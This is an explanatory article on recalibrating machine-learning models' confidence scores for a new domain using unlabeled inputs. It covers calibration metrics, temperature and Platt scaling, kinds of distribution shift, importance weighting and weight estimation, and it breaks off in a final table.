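# Recalibrating model confidence for a new domain using unlabeled inputs

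## Calibration, and what changes when the domain changes

A machine-learning model that labels images or answers questions can usually give each answer a *confidence score*, a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that the answer is right. In an image classifier, the score is the largest of the probabilities it assigns to the possible labels. A language model can also write the score out when a prompt asks for it. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) describes how physicians in medical imaging review the images on which the model has low confidence, so a confident mistake can pass without review.

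A model's raw confidence scores are often too high. A *calibrator* is a small function that converts a raw score into a better estimate of the chance that the model's answer is right. Fitting one requires answers graded as right or wrong. The kind of input for which graded answers exist is the *source domain*. Recalibration without labels means adjusting the calibrator for a new kind of input, the *target domain*, for which there are no graded answers.

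### What it means for confidence to be calibrated

Take all the answers to which a model gives a score of 0.8. If the model is calibrated, about 80 in every 100 of them are right, and the same holds at every other score. Writing S for the score and Y for the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), the condition is

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, for every s between 0 and 1.

The probability here is taken over a population of questions. Calibration therefore depends on both the model and the population, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) stress in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, their study of language models that grade other models' answers. For example, the same model can be calibrated on trivia questions but not on legal ones.

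Suppose a language model answers 200 questions. It gives 100 of its answers a score of 0.9, and 70 of those are right. It gives the other 100 a score of 0.6, and 50 of those are right. Its overall accuracy is 60%. The scores are somewhat useful for ranking answers, since the answers with the higher score are right more often. But as probabilities, the scores are too high, by 20 percentage points in the first group and 10 in the second.

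Two measures of such errors recur throughout the literature. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of answers in bin m, acc is the share of them that are right, conf is their mean confidence and n is the number of answers. The bins usually have equal width, often 10 or 15 of them. Penso prefers bins that hold equal numbers of answers (*adaptive* ECE), because a well-trained model puts most of its answers into the top few equal-width bins and leaves the rest nearly empty. The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability qᵢ and the outcome yᵢ:

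Brier = (1/n) · Σᵢ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²

Image-classification papers often use a version of the Brier score that sums the squared errors over all possible labels. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the scores do not separate right from wrong at all. The table gives these measures for the 200 answers under three ways of scoring them.

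| Scores given to the two groups | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (raw) | 60% | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.255 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 60% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.230 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 60% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.240 |

Replacing 0.9 with 0.7 and 0.6 with 0.5 fixes the calibration without changing accuracy or ranking. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that a calibrator which always maps a higher score to a higher probability leaves the AUROC unchanged in every domain. A good ranking on new questions is therefore not evidence that the probabilities are still calibrated.

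As the last row shows, ECE is zero when every answer gets a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy, but those scores don't help users decide which answers to trust. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the reason to report the Brier score as well. The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that no stated probabilities score better on average than the true ones. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Park, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) uses an old decomposition of the squared error into a calibration part and a part that depends on how far the scores separate the cases. In the example, the raw Brier score of 0.255 consists of 0.025 for miscalibration (half of 0.2² plus half of 0.1²) and 0.230 that changing the two groups' confidence scores cannot remove.

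### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

The most common calibrators have one or two adjustable numbers. A network that chooses among K options first computes a raw number for each, its *logit*, and a function called the softmax then converts the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities. *Temperature scaling* divides every logit by one fitted number T, the temperature, before that conversion:

probability of option k = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

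A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together and lowers the model's confidence, which approaches 1/K for K options as the temperature grows. A temperature below 1 raises confidence. The option with the largest logit still has the highest probability, so the model's answers and accuracy do not change.

Where a language model supplies only a single score s, the calibrator works on its log-odds, logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)). With σ for the function that turns log-odds back into a probability, temperature scaling becomes

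g(s) = σ(logit(s) / T)

and *Platt scaling*, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for an older type of classifier, adds an offset b and writes the slope as a:

g(s) = σ(a · logit(s) + b)

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. A temperature of 2 halves the log-odds, which gives odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. No temperature can move a single score from above 0.5 to below it, but Platt scaling can. With a = 0.5 and b = −1.1, the score of 0.9 becomes 0.5, and a lower b reduces it further. This matters when the model is wrong more often than right on a new kind of question. Afrin and Shihab keep a at zero or above so that the calibrator never reverses the ranking.

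Both calibrators get their parameters from graded answers that the model did not see in training. The model itself stays frozen. The fitting procedure looks for the T, or the a and b, that give the smallest average *log loss* on those answers,

−[y · ln g(s) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − g(s))],

which is a penalty that grows without limit as the calibrator puts more probability on the wrong outcome. Like the Brier score, log loss is a proper scoring rule. With a single parameter the search takes a fraction of a second.

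In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used temperature scaling to reduce a 110-layer image classifier's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A more flexible calibrator, with a full matrix of parameters, overfitted the graded examples and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

### How the problem arose

Guo and colleagues assumed that the training, calibration and test examples all come from one distribution. Around 2019 and 2020, several groups examined what happens when they do not. Ovadia and colleagues distorted the test images of CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, in 16 ways at five strengths each. A temperature fitted on clean images kept the ECE low under mild distortion, but in a quarter of the distorted test sets the ECE was 0.18 or higher. That was still better than using no calibrator. When they scrambled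 some of the input features in data on advertisement clicks, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than the raw model. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) reports a similar failure in text. A temperature of 0.99, fitted for the language model BERT on one sentence-completion test, gave an ECE of 0.85% on that test but 12.83% on a harder successor, where the best temperature was 3.61. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (Tomani, Gruber and colleagues, 2020) reports that, with every standard calibrator tested, overconfidence grew as images were gradually distorted. Its remedy is to fit the calibrator on source images with random noise added, which requires no target data but relies on a guess about the shift. Also in 2020, Park and colleagues proposed using unlabeled inputs from the target domain, as did Pampari and Ermon in *Unsupervised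 Calibration under Covariate Shift*.

The damage varies. In question answering, *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) reports that temperature scaling fitted on one dataset also lowered ECE on three others, though ECE stayed higher on those three than on the first.

### The problem, stated exactly

Somebody who wants to recalibrate a model for a new domain without labels has the following:

- from the source domain, n graded examples (xᵢ, sᵢ, yᵢ), each made up of an input, the model's score and the outcome;
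- from the target domain, m ungraded examples (xⱼ, sⱼ), with no outcome;
- a fixed model, which produces the answers and scores in both domains in the same way.

The task is to find a calibrator g that is accurate on the target domain, so that, for example, about 70% of the target answers for which g(S) is 0.7 are right. This means choosing the temperature, or the slope and offset, that would give the smallest log loss or Brier score on target examples, although neither can be computed without target labels. In much of the image-classification work, researchers first retrain the network on labeled source images and unlabeled target images together, which is called unsupervised domain adaptation. They then freeze the network and face the same calibration problem. In experiments, they usually reserve target labels for measuring the result and for fitting an *oracle calibrator*, which shows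 the best result that can be expected.

For a language model, the unlabeled target data include the model's answers and confidence scores as well as the questions. From these one can work out which topics are common, how long the answers are, how the scores are distributed between 0 and 1, and the model's average confidence. Penso criticises methods that use target inputs only to reweight source examples, because they ignore this average.

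The target data don't include whether each answer is right, so we can compute conf(Bₘ) in the ECE formula for every bin of target answers but acc(Bₘ) for none. If a model answers 1,000 new questions with an average confidence of 0.85, those records are consistent with an accuracy of 85% and also with one of 50%.

### Three kinds of shift

Source labels can fill this gap only if something about them carries over to the target. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, put it bluntly: without assumptions about how the distribution changes, the task is impossible. The usual assumptions come from two ways of writing the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y,

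P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y),

and each holds one factor fixed while another changes. In what follows Pₛ is the source distribution, Pₜ is the target distribution, and y is "right" or "wrong" unless the text says otherwise.

Under **covariate shift**, the inputs change in frequency, but the chance of a correct answer for any given input stays the same: Pₜ(x) ≠ Pₛ(x), while Pₜ(y | x) = Pₛ(y | x). Suppose a language model solves 95% of one-step arithmetic problems and 60% of multi-step ones, and gives both kinds a score of 0.9. In the source data, 80% of the problems are one-step, so the model is right 88% of the time, and a calibrator fitted there maps 0.9 to 0.88. In the target data, only 20% are one-step, so the model is right 67% of the time, but the calibrator still returns 0.88.

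The individual problems in this example have not changed. The calibrator fails because it uses only the score, and the mix of easy and hard problems at each score has changed. Calibrated probabilities can also be too low on the target. Pampari and Ermon constructed a two-class example in which, after calibration on the source, 70 to 80% of the source points with probabilities between 0.7 and 0.8 were positive, as they should be, but nearly 100% of the target points in that band were. In that example, calibrating on the source did worse on the target than leaving the model alone. Covariate shift would do no harm if the model's scores matched the true chance for every input. When they don't, the source labels are still valid for each kind of input, so one can use *importance weights* to give more influence to the source examples that resemble the target.

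Under **label shift**, the share of each label changes, but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same: Pₜ(y) ≠ Pₛ(y), while Pₜ(x | y) = Pₛ(x | y). Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with pneumonia. In an epidemic, more patients have the disease but its symptoms stay the same, so a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia than before.

A language-model case arises when someone selects questions by whether the model answered them correctly. For example, test makers might start with 1,000 questions from the source domain, of which the model gets 800 right, and discard a random half of those 800 to make the test harder. The remaining right answers are a random sample of the original ones, and the wrong answers are unchanged, but accuracy falls from 80% to 67%. The odds of being right have halved for every kind of question, so a calibrated score of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1)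 should become 0.67 (2 to 1). Under covariate shift, the chance of a right answer to each question would have stayed the same, so the two assumptions call for different corrections.

The choice of label also matters. In image classification, the label is normally the object's class, such as "cat" or "truck". If the chance of each class given the image stays the same, then so does the chance that a fixed model's answer is right, and covariate shift carries over from classes to correctness. Label shift does not carry over in this way, because a change in the proportions of cats and trucks can change their mix among the images the model gets right.

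In **conditional shift**, the chance of a correct answer for a given input changes, so Pₜ(y | x) ≠ Pₛ(y | x). It is also called *concept shift* and, in work on tabular data, *Y|X-shift*. The strict definition in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) also requires the distribution of inputs to stay the same, though in practice both can change at once. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the extreme case, in which the input distribution stays the same but every probability p of a positive label becomes 1 − p, so the two tasks contradict each other.

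Milder versions are easy to find with language models. Suppose users ask who leads a certain country, and the model always gives the same name with a score of 0.95. That answer is right in last year's graded records but, after an election, wrong in this year's ungraded records. A fact missing from the input can have the same effect. If users ask how much notice a landlord must give but don't mention a country, a model may give an answer that is correct for most people in the source data and wrong for most people in the target data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) gives missing variables and hidden confounders as the reason such shifts are common in tabular data. It contrasts tabular data with computer vision, where people label the same picture the same way wherever it comes from, and changes in the inputs are the more common problem.

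## Why reweighting source examples can work

Under covariate shift, each domain supplies what the other lacks. The graded source answers show how often the model is right on each kind of input, and that stays the same in the target. The ungraded target inputs show how common each kind of input has become. Importance weighting combines the two by counting each source example more or less heavily. The importance weight of an input x is

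w(x) = Pₜ(x) / Pₛ(x),

or q(x)/p(x) in the notation of Park and colleagues. If an input is three times as frequent in the target as in the source, its weight is 3, and each source example of it counts as three. In practice one has to estimate the weights from unlabeled inputs, but the reasoning is easier to follow with the true ones.

### From source loss to target loss

Let ℓ be the loss on a single answer, such as the log loss or the squared error behind the Brier score, and let s(x) be the model's score for input x. The best calibrator g for the target is the one with the smallest expected loss there. Written out as a sum over inputs and outcomes, that loss is

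Eₜ[ℓ(g(S), Y)] = Σₓ Pₜ(x) · Σᵧ Pₜ(y | x) · ℓ(g(s(x)), y).

Both target probabilities on the right need replacing, and each replacement uses one assumption.

1. Replace Pₜ(y | x) with Pₛ(y | x). This is valid if the chance of a correct answer, given the full input, is the same in both domains.
2. Replace Pₜ(x) with w(x) · Pₛ(x). This is valid if Pₛ(x) is above zero wherever Pₜ(x) is, because otherwise the weight would involve a division by zero. The condition is called *overlap*: every kind of input found in the target also occurs in the source.

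The result contains only source probabilities and the weights:

Eₜ[ℓ(g(S), Y)] = Σₓ Pₛ(x) · w(x) · Σᵧ Pₛ(y | x) · ℓ(g(s(x)), y) = Eₛ[w(X) · ℓ(g(S), Y)].

So the expected target loss equals the weighted expected source loss. The estimate from n graded source examples is (1/n) · Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · ℓ(g(sᵢ), yᵢ). Afrin and Shihab point out that the equality holds for every calibrator g. The temperature, or the slope and offset, that minimises the weighted expected source loss therefore also minimises the expected target loss within the same family.

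When overlap fails, the weighted source loss leaves out part of the target loss. Suppose 10% of the target questions are in Portuguese and the source has none. The weighted source loss then covers only the other 90%. The squared error on any answer lies between 0 and 1, so the true target Brier score could be up to 0.10 higher than the weighted figure. The true weights would also average 0.9 over the source, instead of the 1 they average when overlap holds.

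### Accuracy at a single score

The equality applies to losses that are averages over individual answers. ECE is not one of these, since it depends on the accuracy of groups of answers. To know what a calibrator should return for a given score, one needs the accuracy on the target domain at that score.

Let c(x) be the chance of a correct answer to input x, which is the same in both domains. Among target inputs with score s, the accuracy is

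Eₜ[Y | S = s] = Σ Pₜ(x) · c(x) / Σ Pₜ(x),

where both sums run over the inputs with that score. Replacing Pₜ(x) with w(x) · Pₛ(x), and dividing top and bottom by the source probability of score s, gives

Eₜ[Y | S = s] = Eₛ[w·Y | S = s] / Eₛ[w | S = s].

The numerator is the average of the source outcomes at score s, each multiplied by its weight. The denominator is the average weight at that score, which equals the frequency of s in the target divided by its frequency in the source.

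Suppose a language model gives a score of 0.8 to a set of easy and hard questions, and gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. In the source domain, 75% of the questions with this score are easy, so the accuracy is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80, and the score looks well calibrated. In the target domain, only 25% are easy, so the accuracy is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.60. If the score is equally common in both domains, each easy source question gets a weight of 25/75 = 1/3 and each hard one gets a weight of 75/25 = 3. The table applies these weights to 400 graded source answers.

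| Questions with score 0.8 | Source answers | Right | Weight | Weighted answers | Weighted right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 300 | 270 | 1/3 | 100 | 90 |
| Hard | 100 | 50 | 3 | 300 | 150 |
| Total | 400 | 320 | | 400 | 240 |

The unweighted accuracy is 320/400 = 0.80. The weighted accuracy is 240/400 = 0.60, which matches the target accuracy even though no target answers were graded. If a score of 0.8 were twice as common in the target as in the source, both weights would double and the weighted accuracy would be 480/800, still 0.60.

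The recalibrated score is right only on average. A calibrator that uses just the score returns 0.60 for all of these questions, including the easy ones that the model gets right 90% of the time.

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, turn the formula into a calibrator. They group source examples into bins by score, then divide the total weight of the right answers in each bin by the total weight of all its answers. If the weights are known and lie between a lower limit L and an upper limit U, they prove that the error in every bin is probably small, whatever the data otherwise look like. The bound on the error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows with (U/L)². They also prove that the method converges to the right accuracies with estimated weights, as long as the estimates converge to the true weights, so most of the difficulty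 lies in estimating them.

In the example, U/L is 9, which makes the guaranteed margin 81 times as wide as it would be with equal weights. The actual loss of precision is much smaller. The estimate of 0.60 has a standard error of 3.9 percentage points with the 400 weighted source answers, compared with 2.4 points if it came from 400 graded target answers. About 160 graded target answers would give the same precision as the weighted source answers.

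The estimate gets less precise as the domains become less alike. If only 5% of the source questions with this score were hard, against 95% in the target, each hard question would have a weight of 19. The estimate would then depend almost entirely on 20 of the 400 answers, and its standard error would be about 11 points. Overlap would still hold in the strict sense, which is why Park and colleagues also assume that no weight exceeds a fixed ceiling. Pampari and Ermon cite a related bound, in which the variance of the weighted loss can grow as the two input distributions diverge.

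### When the weights change the answer

Subtracting the source accuracy from the weighted accuracy shows how far the calibrator has to move at each score:

Eₜ[Y | S] − Eₛ[Y | S] = Covₛ(w, Y | S) / Eₛ[w | S].

The covariance is taken among source examples with the same score. It is negative when the model is wrong more often on the inputs that have become more common, which makes target accuracy at that score lower than source accuracy. In the example, it is −0.20. The covariance is zero if all inputs with the same score have the same chance of a correct answer, or if they all have the same weight. Reweighting therefore matters when the mix of easy and hard inputs at a given score changes.

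Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) give another form of the condition in *Expectation Consistency Loss*. They prove that under covariate shift, the accuracy at a given score stays the same if and only if the average chance of correctness over the inputs with that score stays the same. This can hold even when the input distributions differ greatly. In their example, the inputs are single numbers that centre on −0.5 in the source and 0.5 in the target, and both the score and the true chance of correctness depend only on an input's distance from zero. The inputs −1 and 1, for instance, both have a score of 0.75 and a true chance of 0.5. Moving from mostly negative to mostly positive numbers therefore does not change the accuracy at any score. The model is overconfident by the same amount in both domains, so a calibrator fitted on the source works on the target without weights.

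Real datasets are seldom so convenient. When Dong and colleagues calibrated image classifiers on source data, ECE was 1.5% on ImageNet photographs and 55.8% on sketches of the same classes. Reweighting might not close this gap, because few photographs resemble sketches and overlap therefore probably fails as well.

Pampari and Ermon tested the correction on artificial data, where they knew the true weights. They used the two-class example in which nearly all target points with calibrated probabilities between 0.7 and 0.8 were positive. Their calibrator was isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function of any shape. When they applied the true weights to the source examples, it gave probabilities similar to those from a calibrator fitted on target labels. The method can therefore work in the most favourable case, when both assumptions hold and the weights are exact.

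### What the input has to include

The first replacement in the derivation requires the chance of a correct answer given x to be the same in both domains, so x has to include everything that affects this chance and differs in frequency between them. For their language-model judges, Afrin and Shihab define x as the prompt, the candidate answer and the reference answer that the judge compares it with. The score is the judge's probability that the candidate is correct.

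Leaving the reference out of x can break the covariate shift assumption. For example, a grading rule might accept a year as an answer when the reference is also just a year, but reject it when the reference is a full date. If full dates are more common in the target, the same prompt and answer are less likely to pass there. Weights can correct for this if x includes the reference, because the change is then in how often each input occurs. Otherwise, it is a conditional shift. Similarly, adding the user's country to the landlord question can turn a conditional shift into a covariate shift, provided the source includes people from the same countries.

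The derivation also assumes that each input x has a single score s(x). A judge that samples its output might score the same answer 0.9 on one run and 0.6 on another, so Afrin and Shihab count the random seed as part of x. This does not change the weights if the seeds are drawn the same way in both domains. But if the judge's sampling settings change between the source and the target, the two sets of scores come from different functions, and weighting by the inputs does not correct for that.

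The easy and hard questions show that weights calculated from an incomplete input can leave a large error. Suppose someone calculates the weights from each question's topic alone, and both domains have the same mix of topics at every score level. Every weight is then 1, so the estimated target accuracy stays at 0.80 when the true accuracy is 0.60, and no one could detect the error from the weights.

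However, including more information in x makes overlap harder to achieve. Long prompts rarely occur twice, so if x is the exact text, most target inputs have no counterpart in the source. The usual compromise is to calculate weights from a summary of the text, such as word frequencies or a network's internal features. Weights based on the summary and the score together are valid if, among inputs with the same summary and score, the chance of a correct answer is the same in the source and target domains. In the example, the labels "easy" and "hard" would be enough. For real questions, it is hard to know which summary is sufficient, and a later proof shows exactly why ungraded target inputs cannot determine this.

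### When weights only add noise

The simplest summary is the score alone. Someone might compare the distributions of scores in the two domains and give more weight to the scores that have become more common. All answers with the same score then have the same weight, which cancels:

Eₛ[w(S)·Y | S] / Eₛ[w(S) | S] = Eₛ[Y | S].

Such weights therefore don't change the output of a calibrator that can fit the accuracy at each score separately. In the example, the calibrator would still return 0.80 for a score of 0.8.

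Reweighting can help a less flexible calibrator. Suppose a model gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.1, and in both domains its accuracy is 90% when the score is 0.9 and 40% when it is 0.1. The 0.9 score accounts for 80% of source answers but only 20% of target answers, so source answers scored 0.9 get a weight of 1/4 and those scored 0.1 get a weight of 4. The table shows what each calibrator returns when it minimises log loss.

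| Score | True accuracy | Temperature scaling, no weights | Temperature scaling, weighted | Platt scaling, with or without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

Temperature scaling is symmetric about 0.5. If it maps 0.9 to 0.84, it must map 0.1 to 0.16, so it cannot match both accuracies. Without weights, the fitted temperature is about 1.3, which fits the score of 0.9 more closely because most source examples have that score. Weighting raises the temperature to about 3.3 to better fit the score of 0.1, the most common in the target. This reduces the part of the target Brier score due to miscalibration from 0.047 to 0.014. Platt scaling has an offset that lets it fit both accuracies exactly, so the weights do not improve it. A controlled test by Afrin and Shihab relies on the same principle, using true accuracies that Platt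 scaling cannot fit exactly.

Shimodaira (2000) gave the general rule in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, for models with a fixed number of parameters fitted by maximum likelihood (equivalently, by minimising log loss). With a large enough sample, the ratios Pₜ(x)/Pₛ(x) are the best weights if the model is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the true probabilities. Equal weights are best if the model is *well specified*, meaning that some setting does match them.

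Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof that a well-specified model needs no weights. The true parameters minimize expected log loss at every input, so they also minimize it under any mix of inputs. A misspecified model has to trade errors on some inputs against errors on others. As *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains, fitting without weights then finds the model closest to the truth on the source inputs, which can be far from the best one for the target.

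Unnecessary weights make the estimate less precise. Suppose the model got 80% of both the easy and the hard questions right. The weighted and unweighted estimates from the 400 source answers would both centre on 80%, but weighting would raise the standard error from 2.0 to 3.1 percentage points.

Later work strengthened the case for fitting well-specified models without reweighting. Shimodaira had proved only that equal weights are the best weighting in the limit of very large samples. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that, under certain regularity conditions and with a large enough sample, no method can improve on the unweighted fit's worst-case error by more than a constant factor. This result holds even if the weights are unbounded. For misspecified models, they prove that the weighted fit is the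 best possible in some worst cases, provided the weights are bounded.

In Shimodaira's terms, a calibrator is well specified if its output can match the chance of a correct answer for every full input. Calibrators often have only one or two parameters, and even a flexible one uses only the score. Suppose easy questions with a 0.9 chance of a correct answer and hard questions with a 0.5 chance all get a score of 0.8. No function of the score can return both 0.9 and 0.5. In that case, weights can improve even a calibrator that fits the accuracy at every score. Ge and colleagues argue that well-specified models are becoming the more relevant case because large networks can represent almost any relationship between inputs and outcomes, but this argument does not apply to calibrators, which see only the score.

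For samples of moderate size, Shimodaira found that the best choice lies between equal weights and full weights. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes his compromise, which raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. This makes the fit more stable but biased. In the example, λ = 1/2 changes the weights from 1/3 and 3 to about 0.58 and 1.73. The standard error falls from 3.9 to 2.9 points, but the estimated accuracy becomes 0.70, halfway between the source accuracy and the true target accuracy. Shimodaira selected the weights with a criterion that estimates the expected loss from the sample.

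## Estimating the weights from unlabeled inputs

The true weights are unknown except in artificial data, so the usual approach is to estimate the ratio Pₜ(x)/Pₛ(x) directly from a sample of inputs from each domain. This requires no grading, because the only label it uses is the domain each input came from.

### From a domain classifier to weights

A *domain classifier* is a model trained to tell source inputs from target inputs. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, apply one to prompts. With n source inputs and m target inputs, the standard procedure is:

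1. Convert each input into a list of numbers, such as a sentence embedding, which places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. Label the source inputs 0 and the target inputs 1.
3. Train a classifier on the combined inputs to estimate c(x), the chance that input x comes from the target.
4. Convert its output into a weight, ŵ(x) = (n/m) · c(x) / (1 − c(x)).
5. Divide the weights by their mean over the source examples, so that they average 1.

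Step 4 comes from Bayes' rule. In the combined data, the expected number of copies of x is n · Pₛ(x) from the source and m · Pₜ(x) from the target. The odds that x comes from the target are therefore

c(x) / (1 − c(x)) = m · Pₜ(x) / (n · Pₛ(x)),

and multiplying by n/m leaves the importance weight. With 1,000 source inputs and 250 target inputs, for example, an input that is equally common in both domains has c = 0.2. Its odds are 1 to 4, and multiplying by 1,000/250 gives the correct weight of 1. Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, instead resample one of the two sets until the sizes match, which makes the factor 1.

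The factor n/m cancels in step 5, but it matters to anyone who clips the weights at a fixed value or inspects their mean before normalising. Normalising also introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows if the variance of the weights is finite. A more practical problem is that a flexible classifier can memorise the source inputs in its training data and give them outputs that are too low. Computing each weight with a classifier that was not trained on that input avoids this.

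With equal numbers of source and target inputs, a classifier output of 0.50 gives a weight of 1, and an output of 0.90 gives 9. Small errors in outputs near 1 have large effects on the weight. Raising the output from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the weight, from 49 to 99, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 increases the weight by only 4%. The classifier's accuracy does not measure such errors, since outputs of 0.90 and 0.99 both count as a prediction of "target". Its probabilities have to be well calibrated, particularly where it has few source examples to learn from.

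Park and colleagues bound this amplification. If no weight exceeds U, the mean squared error of the weights is at most (1 + U)⁴ times that of the classifier's probabilities. For U = 9 the factor is 10,000, so a root-mean-square error of 0.01 in the probabilities could cause one of up to 1 in the weights. For U = 99, the same error in the probabilities could cause an error of up to 100. These are worst cases, but they show why most methods try to limit the largest weights.

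### Estimating the ratio without a classifier

Several older methods fit the weights without training a domain classifier:

- **Kernel mean matching** chooses a weight for each source example so that the weighted average of the source features matches the average of the target features. The features come from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The method gives weights for the source examples at hand but no formula for new inputs.
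- **KLIEP** (the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure) models the ratio as a sum of kernels. It makes the average logarithm of the ratio over the target inputs as large as possible, while keeping the average ratio over the source inputs at 1. This brings the reweighted source distribution as close as the model allows to the target distribution.
- **Least-squares fitting**, as in the method uLSIF, minimises the squared difference between the estimated and true ratios. The true ratio is unknown, but ½Eₛ[(ŵ − w)²] equals ½Eₛ[ŵ²] − Eₜ[ŵ] plus a constant, and both averages can come from unlabeled samples. When the model is a sum of kernels, the solution has a closed form, so fitting is fast.

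Like domain classifiers, these methods avoid estimating two densities separately and dividing them, which tends to compound the errors (Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues, 2025, *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*). For text, a domain classifier is often more convenient because any classifier that works on embeddings can be used, whereas the kernel methods depend on a good measure of similarity.

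Uchiyama and colleagues use a pretrained model, CLIP, instead of a new estimator. CLIP scores how well an image matches a text. Because of how CLIP is trained, this score approximates, up to a constant, the logarithm of a density ratio, which is the image's frequency among images that fit the text divided by its frequency among all images. A prompt such as "A photo of pets" can therefore replace a sample of target images. When they used the resulting weights to train a new image–text model, its accuracy on pet photographs was 2 to 8 percentage points higher at some stages of training. The experiment did not test calibration, and a short prompt describes a target domain only roughly.

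### Effective sample size

Even exact weights reduce precision, because a few examples can come to dominate the average. *Effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted examples that would carry about as much information as the weighted ones:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

Suppose five graded answers have weights 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The effective sample size is the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares, which is 8²/20 = 3.2. It would be 5 if all the weights were equal and close to 1 if one weight were much larger than the others combined. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the effective sample size.

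The 400 easy and hard source answers in the earlier example, with weights of 1/3 and 3, have an effective sample size of 171. The standard errors gave a slightly lower figure of about 160 graded target answers. The two figures differ because the formula for effective sample size uses only the weights, while the standard error also depends on how the outcomes vary.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, connect this loss of precision to the distance between the domains. They use the quantity

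d₂ = Σₓ Pₜ(x)² / Pₛ(x) = Eₛ[w²],

whose logarithm is the *Rényi divergence* of order 2. It is 1 when the domains are identical and grows as they move apart. Since the true weights average 1 over the source, their variance is d₂ − 1. In large samples, the share of examples that remains effective, n_eff/n, approaches 1/d₂, as Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) prove in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*.

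For a loss between 0 and 1, the variance of the weighted loss is at most d₂ minus the square of the expected target loss R. From this Cortes and colleagues derive a guarantee for a fixed calibrator and known weights no larger than M. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + 2M · ln(1/δ) / (3n) + √(2 · d₂ · ln(1/δ) / n),

where R̂ is the weighted loss on n source examples. In the example, M is 3 and d₂ is 2.33. With 400 source answers and δ = 0.05, the true target Brier score could exceed the weighted estimate by 0.20, against 0.13 if all the weights were 1. Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows with d₂, so a cleverer proof could not remove the dependence.

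The weights often have no upper bound. For example, if the inputs in the two domains follow normal distributions with the same spread but different means, the ratio grows without limit in one direction, although d₂ is finite. Cortes and colleagues prove a guarantee for this case too, but its margin shrinks more slowly, as 1/n^(3/8) instead of 1/n^(1/2).

When the source is much narrower than the target, d₂ becomes infinite. For normal distributions, this happens once the source's standard deviation is about 0.71 times the target's or less. In a simulated classification task, weighting worked well at a ratio of 0.75, but at 0.3 the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training examples. Few source points lay far from the centre, and those had enormous weights.

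All these results assume the weights are known. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) addresses the harder problem of estimating weights that have no upper limit, and says that much of the earlier work assumes the weights either have a limit or are known exactly.

### Choosing a representation for text

Lin and colleagues consider estimating ratios on raw text infeasible. Three kinds of summary are commonly used instead. Word counts are simple and capture topic and vocabulary, but they lose word order and most information about the reasoning a question requires. A sentence embedding condenses the meaning into a few hundred numbers, but an easy and a hard question about the same subject may have almost the same embedding. Hidden states, the numbers a language model computes internally while reading a prompt, may contain more information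 about how difficult the question is for that model, but they also reflect formatting, style and much else unrelated to correctness.

Suppose we extend the example of easy and hard questions so that 90% of the source questions use American spelling and 90% of the target questions use British spelling. Spelling is unrelated to difficulty and does not affect whether the model is right, so the true target accuracy is still 0.60. The table shows the results with exact weights calculated from different features.

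| Features behind the weights | Largest weight | Effective sample size (of 400) | Estimated target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty and spelling | 27 | 21 | 0.60 |
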